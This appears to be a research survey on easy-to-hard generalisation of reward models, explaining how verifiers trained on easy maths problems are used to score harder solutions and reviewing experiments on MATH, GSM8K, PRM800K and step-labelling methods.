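# Easy-to-hard generalisation of reward models: training evaluators on easy problems and using them to score harder solutions

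## What the method does and why it might work

A reward model is a learned model that scores another model's output. Easy-to-hard generalisation of reward models means training one on problems that people can mark reliably, then using it to score solutions to harder problems that nobody has marked. The method responds to a limit of ordinary training, which needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, either to provide good examples or to rate the model's answers. Such a person is easy to find for school arithmetic but may not exist for an open mathematical conjecture. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, find the same difficulty in AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear marking criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. They list training on easier tasks as one of two leading candidates for teaching models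 to do such work.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, claim that a reward model trained only on easy competition problems can score solutions to hard ones well enough to improve the model that generates those solutions. Mathematics is convenient for testing this because its problems are graded by difficulty and have definite answers.

### The parts and the procedure

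The method uses two models. The generator writes solutions. The evaluator, also called a reward model or verifier, takes a problem and a solution and returns a score, often an estimated probability that the solution is correct.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a grade-school problem about a kennel with three German shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. The problem is to find how much food the dogs need in a week, and the answer is 147 kilograms. One of the paper's generators calculated 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms for the German shepherd and 2 × 7 = 14 for the bulldogs, giving a total of 49.

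Outcome supervision labels a whole solution, usually by its final answer. This solution gets a 0 because its answer is 49 and the correct answer is 147. Process supervision labels every step. A marker could pass the first line, because one German shepherd does eat 35 kilograms in a week, but would fail the second, which multiplies the number of bulldogs by the number of days and leaves out how much they eat. Training on outcome labels produces an outcome reward model (ORM), and training on step labels produces a process reward model (PRM). A PRM scores each step, so users need a rule for combining the scores, such as multiplying them or taking the lowest.

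Now suppose the generator writes six solutions to the kennel problem. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Final answer | Solutions | Evaluator scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 147 | 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 56 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns the most common answer, 49, without using the evaluator. Best-of-n (here n is 6) keeps the solution with the highest score and returns 56, a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that the evaluator scores highly. Weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and returns 147. If r(x, y) is the score of solution y to problem x, best-of-n picks the solution yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), while weighted voting picks the answer a with the largest sum of r(x, yᵢ) over all solutions ending in a.

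The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Split the problems by difficulty. Keep questions and answers for the easy ones, and only the questions for the hard ones.
2. Label solutions to the easy problems, either as wholes or step by step.
3. Train the evaluator on those labels.
4. Turn to the hard problems. Either sample many solutions and let the evaluator rank them, or use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scored well.
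5. Test whether the evaluator's scores still track correctness on hard problems, using answers that played no part in training.

The fourth step is the reason for using a learned evaluator. A program that compares final answers with an answer key is accurate and takes little compute, but it can't be used on a problem without a key. The evaluator needs only the question and the proposed solution.

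### Ranking with a trained verifier

The ranking half of the method goes back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Language models of the time did badly on them. They wrote their solutions piece by piece and had no mechanism for correcting mistakes, so one early error usually spoiled the rest. But among a hundred attempts, there was a fair chance that at least one had no errors.

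Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a generator for only two passes over the 7,500 training problems, because further training made its solutions too similar. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. They then trained a separate verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained on the same problems but gave a single answer. They estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size.

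Some of their other findings give reason to doubt that a verifier will carry over to harder problems. With few training problems the verifier didn't help, which they attributed to its fitting the particular correct answers before it learned more general features of sound reasoning. Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 and then fell, apparently because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that fool the verifier. A small verifier also worked remarkably well with a large generator, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Heuristics that work on the problems they were learned from may not work on others. Since the training and test problems were of the same kind, the experiment could not show whether the verifier would still work on harder ones.

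### Why checking might carry over

The case for transfer starts from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the computational form of this idea to the distinction between P and NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

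*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a more direct picture for chains of reasoning, in which each intermediate conclusion is a point and each valid inference is an arrow from one point to the next. Solving a problem means finding a path from the givens to the answer, while checking a solution means following a proposed path and confirming that each arrow is valid. If there were ten plausible moves at each of eight steps, the solver would face up to 100 million sequences, while the checker would have eight arrows to check.

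Even if checking a solution is easier than producing one, a reward model still has to learn how to do it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response to a problem at least δ above every incorrect one. The paper shows theoretically that a model can learn to do this without learning to generate correct responses. An evaluator could therefore, in principle, be good at marking solutions to problems it could not solve.

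*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence from recent models. Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad-level problems. Each model then marked its own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both, so a higher marking score means that the model rejected more bad steps than good ones.

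In the same study, however, weaker models approved nearly everything, and the ranking of models as checkers roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some baseline of solving ability. If so, checking is easier than solving but still depends on it, and an evaluator can be too weak to check the problems it is given.

The other half of the argument is that a hard problem may be hard because the solver has to find and combine many steps, while each step, once written down, is no harder to check than a step in an easy problem. Sun and colleagues give an example from the hardest of their five difficulty levels. A robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the problem asks for the length of a hallway it goes down in 90 seconds at the same speed. In their sample, 139 solutions gave 36 metres and only 99 gave the right answer,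 10. The solution they print for 36 mixes hours and seconds in one equation. Their evaluator gave such solutions low scores, so the summed score was 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, and weighted voting recovered the right answer. They chose the case as an illustration, but it shows the kind of mistake the argument depends on, because an evaluator can learn to spot mixed-up units on easy problems.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that correctness is local, meaning that someone who can see the problem and the earlier steps can judge the next step without knowing how the solution will continue. Their verifier takes the problem and the solution so far and answers yes if the latest step follows validly from what came before. It accepts a solution if it answers yes at every step.

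### Where the transfer can break

Hard problems may require kinds of steps that easy problems do not contain. An evaluator trained on thousands of linear equations has learned nothing about when a solver may invoke a theorem on the distribution of sequences. Learning theory gives no general guarantee that an evaluator trained on easy problems will work on hard ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) works out how many labelled examples suffice to learn a good verifier, but its guarantees apply when later problems come from the same distribution as the training examples. Easy-to-hard generalisation deliberately breaks that condition. Balcan and colleagues drop the condition, but they then need expert feedback on each new solution or a supply of correct solutions to each problem, and neither is available for hard problems.

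Some errors also can't be detected by checking each step in isolation. In one olympiad solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but dealt with only one. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. An open-weight verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved both steps, while the human markers rejected them. To catch a missing case, a checker has to notice what the proof leaves out. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their framework, which does not certify that a solution makes progress towards the answer, so a series of true statements that gets no closer to it would pass.

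Longer solutions are harder to mark correctly even if neither of these things happens. If an evaluator judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a five-step solution right about 90% of the time, but every step of a twenty-step solution only about 67% of the time. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so an evaluator could be as accurate per step on hard problems as on easy ones and still be noticeably worse at marking whole solutions.

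Experiments are needed to show how much these objections matter. Results for models trained to answer questions directly give reason for caution. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that gains from training at one difficulty level shrink as the test problems move further from that level. The method is based on the hypothesis that evaluators generalise better than these models do.

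### The difference from weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers have also studied a related way to supervise models on work beyond people's own ability. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) use a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, including hard ones on which it is unreliable, and a much larger model trains on those labels in the hope that it will not copy the mistakes. In the easy-to-hard set-up, the labels are reliable but cover only problems up to a certain difficulty, so the model has no mistaken labels to copy on harder problems but also no guidance.

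Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. They typically found a recovery of about half on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, but much poorer results for reward modelling.

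They also tested the easy-to-hard case separately, on chess puzzles rated for difficulty by how well human players do on them. Models trained on easy puzzles, with ratings below cut-offs between 800 and 1,300, improved on the test set as a whole. But on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. These models were generators, trained to find the first move. The experiment did not test whether an evaluator would transfer better, a question Sun and colleagues took up.

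Burns and colleagues thought it unclear which set-up is closer to the real problem. The answer depends largely on whether people know the limits of their competence. Markers who can identify the problems that are beyond them produce easy-to-hard data, while those who mark everything with equal confidence produce weak-to-strong data, whatever the experimenters intended.

### Why old competition problems still serve as a test

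Most of the experiments use MATH, a set of 12,500 American competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained on the easy levels solved only 12% to 15% of the hard test problems when it gave a single answer, but these levels are no longer hard for leading models. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on MATH500, the 500 problems that researchers commonly use as a test. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a separate ranking, had a top score of 96.4% in January 2026 and no longer covers new models because scores have saturated.

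These experiments therefore test transfer, and their accuracy figures are not a guide to what AI can do now. Because the hard problems have known answers, researchers can withhold those answers during training and use them afterwards to check whether the evaluator was right. Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to measure whether training generalised to a task that nobody can mark.

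## Splitting problems by difficulty and measuring the generator alone

Researchers first have to decide which problems count as easy. These should be problems that people can mark reliably, since they supply all the labels. The remaining hard problems should include some that the generator usually fails, because an evaluator can't add much to a generator that is nearly always right.

Researchers also need to know how well the generator does on the hard problems without the evaluator. The simplest baseline is a single answer from a generator trained only on easy problems, but ranking 256 solutions with an evaluator uses far more computation. Majority voting over the same 256 solutions is a fairer baseline. Training a generator on labelled problems of every level is also useful, because it shows how much the missing hard labels would have helped.

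### The set-up of the main experiment

Sun and colleagues tested on MATH500 and set aside another 500 MATH problems, from all five levels, for validation (checking progress during training). The other 11,500 problems formed the training pool. Levels 1 to 5 occur in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, make up a little under half.

The generators were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a model made by training Code Llama, a programming model, further on mathematics. The solutions printed in MATH skip many steps, which makes them hard for a model to imitate, so Sun and colleagues used two collections of solutions written by stronger models as a stand-in for human demonstrations. In PRM800K, a base version of GPT-4 (one without chat-assistant training) wrote the solutions, and people marked each step. In MetaMath, ChatGPT wrote the solutions,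 and the step labels come from an automatic procedure called Math-Shepherd. MetaMath also contains grade-school problems from GSM8K, which Sun and colleagues kept because they are generally easier than MATH problems.

They trained most of their generators by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it imitates example solutions. They also tried in-context learning, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning gave clearly better results, so the fine-tuned generators serve as the baseline.

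### What "no supervision on hard problems" leaves out

Fine-tuning used no labels from the hard problems, but Llemma was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, which may well have included hard problems with solutions, possibly even some from MATH. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which wrote the demonstrations, may have been trained on similar text. Easy labels could therefore work by bringing out an ability the model already had. That would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the method works on problems unlike anything in the training text.

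Sun and colleagues also used some hard answers, which nobody would have in a real application. During reinforcement learning, they chose which version of each model to keep based on its accuracy on a validation set that included problems from levels 4 and 5.

### Easy training nearly matched full training

The table shows the percentage of all MATH500 problems that each fine-tuned generator solved with one answer per problem and with majority voting over 256 answers.

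| Model and data | All levels, one answer | Easy only, one answer | All levels, 256 votes | Easy only, 256 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| 7B, MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| 34B, PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| 34B, MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 | 45.6 | 43.4 |

The generators trained on easy problems scored within 3.2 points of those trained on the full set, despite having fewer than half as many MATH problems. Voting made a much bigger difference, raising the easy-trained 7B generator's score on PRM800K from 19.8% to 36.0%. An evaluator that ranks 256 of this generator's solutions must raise the score above 36.0% to improve on voting.

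On the hard problems alone, the easy-trained 7B generators were slightly ahead, with 12.2% against 9.9% on PRM800K and 14.9% against 13.7% on MetaMath. These leads are too small to mean much. The reported percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems are hard, so the leads are about six problems on PRM800K and three on MetaMath. Training on hard problems alone gave 13.0% and 15.3%, one or two problems better than easy-only training. The paper also reports different overall scores, 30.0% in one table and 28.8% in another, for what appears to be the same easy-trained 7B MetaMath generator. Hard labels brought no visible benefit on hard problems, but these results don't show that easy problems make better training data.

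On PRM800K, the small overall advantage of training on every level came from the easy test problems, of which the generator trained this way solved about 77 and the easy-trained one about 67. The results for programming were similar. Sun and colleagues tested Code Llama on 500 problems from APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition tiers. The 34B model solved 8.0% after training on introductory problems and 7.8% after training on all three tiers. The 7B model did worse after introductory training (4.0%) than after training on all three tiers (5.2%), but the shortfall was on the introductory problems.

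### Do generators transfer badly?

Sun and colleagues motivate their method partly by the claim that generators trained on easy tasks often fail to generalise to hard ones, but their own baselines give that claim little support. The easy-trained 7B generator solved 28.2% of the easy problems and 12.2% of the hard ones on PRM800K, but almost any generator would do much worse on harder problems.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies deductive reasoning, defines the generalisation gap as average accuracy at the difficulties used in training minus average accuracy at greater difficulties. By that definition, the PRM800K generator has a gap of 16 points. The generator trained only on hard problems solved 13.0% of them, so nearly all of the gap remains when the generator is trained on hard problems. To isolate transfer, one has to compare how generators with different training perform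 on the same hard problems.

A tie in that comparison could mean either that easy training taught skills that carry over or that neither kind of training taught much. Sun and colleagues suspect that lower-quality demonstrations, like those in PRM800K, teach a model little beyond the format of a solution, while better ones teach it how to solve problems. This would fit their results, in which the gaps between easy-only and full fine-tuning were under a point on PRM800K and larger on MetaMath.

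The model may also be too weak to learn from hard problems. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, used the same split on four subjects from MATH and trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% overall after training on levels 1 to 3 and 36.6% after training on all five. Training on the easier levels also gave better results on level 5, at 14.9% against 12.5%. Theשmaller training set doesn't explain the gain, because a random sample from all levels, cut to the size of the easy set, did worse than the full set. Yadav and colleagues think that small models so rarely solve the hardest problems that training on them adds mostly noise. The 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either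 training set, at 46.9% and 47.0%, and they expect hard problems to become the better training data for models above 70 billion parameters. If the two training sets give similar results for a weak generator, they may therefore not do so for a strong one.

The case for evaluators depends on whether their rankings beat majority voting on hard problems, which they could still do even if generators transfer well. But the evaluators' contribution has to be measured against a stronger baseline than the original motivation implied.

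### How much of the supervision gap easy data recovers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the transfer of generators more directly. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one that had seen no examples, one trained on easy examples and one trained on hard examples. From these they calculated the supervision gap recovered:

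(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model scores 40% on the hard test questions with no examples, 52% after easy training and 55% after hard training, easy training has recovered 12 of the 15 points gained from hard training, or 80%. The performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments is a similar measure, but its baseline is the weak supervisor's accuracy rather than the strong model's accuracy before easy or hard training.

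Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science from ARC, high-school and college science from MMLU, trivia requiring several facts from StrategyQA, and GSM8K. They counted ARC questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard, and GSM8K problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six or more as hard. They left out the problems in between, which gives a cleaner separation than cutting MATH between levels 3 and 4. They gave their main model, Llama-2-70B, only eight or ten examples in its prompt. In other runs they trained on 160 examples, whether easy or hard, so that the amount of data could not explain the result.

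Training on easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from training on hard ones, but some of these estimates are much more precise than others. The estimate was 96% (±10 points) for ARC split by grade level, 79% (±60) for GSM8K, and 72% (±93) for StrategyQA, which is compatible with no recovery at all. The ratio becomes unstable when hard training adds little, because its denominator is then close to zero. Sun and colleagues avoided such ratios because their easy-trained models sometimes beat the ones trained on every level.

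Hase and colleagues believe that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it entirely new skills. Their GSM8K results support this, since Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of the problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight, and it is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. To check whether the examples merely conveyed the format, they also tried trivially simple questions laid out in the same way. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before, and another model they tried, Qwen-72B, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA.

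Recovery also fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade science still recovered 57%. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave better accuracy on MMLU when at least 10% of them were wrong and hard labels were wrong twice as often.

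### Rating difficulty by what models get wrong

MATH levels and school grades describe what people find difficult. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to rate exam questions and students together. They chose its simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly:

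P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. A fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

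The answers came from a public leaderboard that had between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. Using only a quarter of the models gave almost the same Rasch rankings. The rankings also held for newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fitting, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. More elaborate versions of the method gave odd results, and one placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

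Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven generators of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, whether the test problems were easier or harder. In the more distant bins, some models were less accurate than before fine-tuning.

This can be consistent with the high recovery that Hase and colleagues reported, because the two studies measure different things. On ARC, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered nearly the whole gap, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin. These findings can both be true if hard examples don't help much either, because easy data can recover all of a very small gap. Hase and colleagues also mainly used a base model that needed examples to show what it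 could do, whereas Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain and more to lose. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, the accuracy of every model they tried fell, and they had to replace those solutions with ones the models had written. Some of the falls below zero-shot accuracy may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the gap in difficulty.

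The training method also affects how well models generalise to harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small instances of a task improved results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. GRPO transferred best.

Kordi and colleagues trained generators in all of these experiments. They did not train an evaluator on one bin and test it on the others, so their result is only indirect evidence about evaluators. It gives a reason to expect an evaluator's accuracy to fall as the gap in difficulty grows, but it doesn't show how fast.

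### Where human and model ratings disagree

Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlate weakly with their model-based difficulty ratings. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving fell in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college-level question about classifying an enzyme fell in the easiest bin. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. *RIDE* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only 0.34 between human difficulty ratings of maths problems and difficulty estimated from the answers of 35 models.

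Human difficulty levels, such as MATH's, can still separate large groups of problems even when they are a poor guide to any single one. In Sun and colleagues' results, levels 1 to 3 were clearly easier for the generator on average. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 MATH problems, so they could not test whether levels 1 to 5 track how hard problems are for models.

In the MATH experiment, levels 1 to 3 are easy for the people who write and mark such problems, but the 7B generator trained on PRM800K failed 72% of the test problems at those levels. An evaluator trained on levels 1 to 3 therefore learns from many problems that are hard for its generator, and some level 4 and 5 problems may be no harder for a model than these. The jump in difficulty between the two groups is probably smaller for the models than the labels suggest.

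### Training on one level at a time

Splitting problems into two groups also hides how quickly transfer fades. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign new difficulty levels to MATH problems using a written rubric, then trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on one level at a time. They emphasise an asymmetry in the 7B model, which scored 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5 but only 52.0% on level 5 after training on level 1. The model's scores before training change how this asymmetry should be interpreted.

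| Training level | 7B on level 1 | 7B on level 5 | 7B on new level 5 problems | 3B on new level 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 97.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The untrained 7B model scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5. Training on level 5 lowered its level 1 score by one point, to 94.5%, and training on level 1 left its level 5 score at 52.0%. The gap between those two scores therefore almost entirely reflects how hard the problems are. The first two columns of scores also come from the problem sets used for training, so the model that scored 64.0% had been trained on the problems it was tested on.

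The final two columns use separate test problems. The 7B model's scores on these barely changed, regardless of its training. The 3B model gained 10 points on level 5 from training on level 1 and 22.5 from training on level 3, compared with 25 from training on level 5 itself. By Hase and colleagues' measure, training on level 1 recovered 40% of the level 5 gain, and training on level 3 recovered 90%. This matches their finding that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, but the numbers are rough. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 test problems per level, and Chen and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep based on its accuracy on the same test.

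They also found that the choice of training data can have little effect on a benchmark score. On MATH as a whole, the 7B model scored 74.0% after reinforcement learning on the training problems and the same after reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves. If training on the test problems brings no advantage, a tie between easy and hard training data is not surprising.

### Choosing a split in practice

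Problems are best rated by both human judgement and model performance. Human ratings should set the boundary between easy and hard problems, because they show where people can no longer label solutions reliably. Model ratings show whether the problems beyond that boundary are also hard for the generator. A split based on model ratings alone would put the college enzyme question among the easy problems, even though many labellers could not mark it.

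Item response theory requires knowing which answers were right, so it works on a benchmark with an answer key but not on open problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) lists some alternatives, including estimating difficulty from a model's internal activations and asking a model which of two problems is harder. Asking a model to rate a problem directly is risky, at least as a substitute for human ratings. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, found that language models are poor direct judges of how hard maths questions are for American school pupils. Having models play a classroom of pupils and fitting item response theory to their answers worked much better, giving correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with real results.

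Splitting problems into several difficulty levels is better than splitting them into two, because it shows whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. For example, a researcher could train on levels 1 and 2 and report accuracy on levels 3, 4 and 5 separately. The training problems should also cover a range of difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher, students trained only on very easy or only on very hard maths problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture. When labels stop at level 3, this means using all of levels 1 to 3, not just the easiest problems.

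The training sets being compared should be the same size, as they were for Hase and colleagues, so that the effect of difficulty isn't confused with that of quantity. The validation set should contain only easy problems, so that hard answers don't influence which model the researcher keeps. At least some of the hard test problems should be newer than the generator's pretraining text, which is the surest way to know that the generator hasn't already read the solutions.

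## Labelling easy solutions by final answer or by step

Once the problems are split, the easy ones need labelled solutions. These labels are the procedure's only source of reliable judgement. A program can compare each final answer with the answer key, or people can mark every step. A model can also label steps, either by finishing each partial solution many times or by acting as a judge. Checking final answers takes almost no effort, whereas marking steps takes trained people or a lot of computation, so the practical question is how much step labels improve the evaluator.

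### Final-answer labels and the training loss

Like Cobbe and colleagues, Sun and colleagues made their outcome labels by sampling solutions and checking the final answers. They took 32 solutions per problem and kept the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions between 1:3 and 3:1, which limits how much an evaluator can gain just by recognising which problems are easy.

A final-answer check passes any solution with the right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a problem about a man called Tyrion who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still gave the right total of 12 masks in two days. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang,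 Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check correct-answer solutions at four levels of difficulty and found that such cases became more common as problems got harder. Final-answer labels are therefore most reliable on easy problems, where this method uses them.

An ORM trains on these labels with the cross-entropy loss. If y is a solution's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r is the evaluator's score between 0 and 1, the loss is:

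L(ORM) = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so training pushes scores towards the labels. A PRM uses the same expression for each of a solution's K steps and adds up the results:

L(PRM) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], for i = 1 to K

In practice, an ORM usually makes predictions throughout a solution too, but its target is the same at every step. If a solution goes wrong at step five, the ORM's target at step two is 0, while the PRM's is 1. The ORM learns to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end with the right answer.

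### Paying people to mark steps

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed annotators a grade-school problem from GSM8K, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the first major mistake was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". The final dataset left out ambiguous problems and annotators who often disagreed with others, about a fifth of the data, and contained 1,560 marked solutions with 9,856 step labels.

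OpenAI then did this on a far larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, or around 11 labels per solution. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because that might have biased them towards one route. To be hired, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

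To choose which solutions people would label, Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained a PRM on the labels collected so far and selected solutions that it scored highly but that had wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so a human label was likely to correct it. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking them at random.

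Labellers mostly stopped at the first mistake. Step labels therefore give the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, and also show where the mistake is when it is incorrect. Without an answer key, step labelling should take people little extra work, because they already have to find a mistake or read to the end to judge whether a solution is right.

### Estimating step labels from continuations

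Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after step i, had a second model (the completer) finish it N times, and counted how many of the N continuations reached the known answer a*. This count gives two possible labels:

- Soft label: yᵢ = (number of continuations ending in a*) / N
- Hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one continuation ends in a*, and 0 otherwise

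In the kennel problem, three German shepherds eat 5 kilograms a day each, two bulldogs eat 3 each, and the weekly total is 147 kilograms. Suppose a solution gives the bulldogs 5 kilograms by mistake and the completer finishes each partial solution eight times. The counts are invented.

| Step | Continuations reaching 147 | Soft label | Hard label | Human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Right |
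| 2. The bulldogs eat 2 × 5 = 10 kg a day | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | Wrong |
| 3. Together they eat 25 kg a day | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Not needed |
| 4. In a week they eat 25 × 7 = 175 kg | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Not needed |

One continuation after step 2 corrected the slip, so the hard label marks a bad step as correct. This happens more often with more continuations. If the completer recovers from a mistake 5% of the time, the hard label marks that mistake as correct 19% of the time with four continuations and 34% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the manual labels 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the manual ones as continuations were added, though evaluators trained on either kind performed about equally well.

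A completer that is too weak causes the opposite error, giving a correct step a 0. A completer that finishes a sound partial solution correctly half the time will fail all eight attempts only 0.4% of the time, but one that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight 66% of the time. Continuation labels are therefore much more reliable on problems the completer can usually solve. Wang and colleagues found that label quality dropped noticeably when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data.

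This method needs an answer key but no human marking. It does require extra computation, since a ten-step solution takes about 80 continuations at eight per step. Wang and colleagues labelled roughly 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way.

### Comparisons without a difficulty split

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K's worked solutions, sampled 96 solutions to each test problem, and chose among them by majority voting or by voting weighted by ORM or PRM scores. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often human annotators found a bad step in solutions with the right final answer.

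| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Right answer, bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
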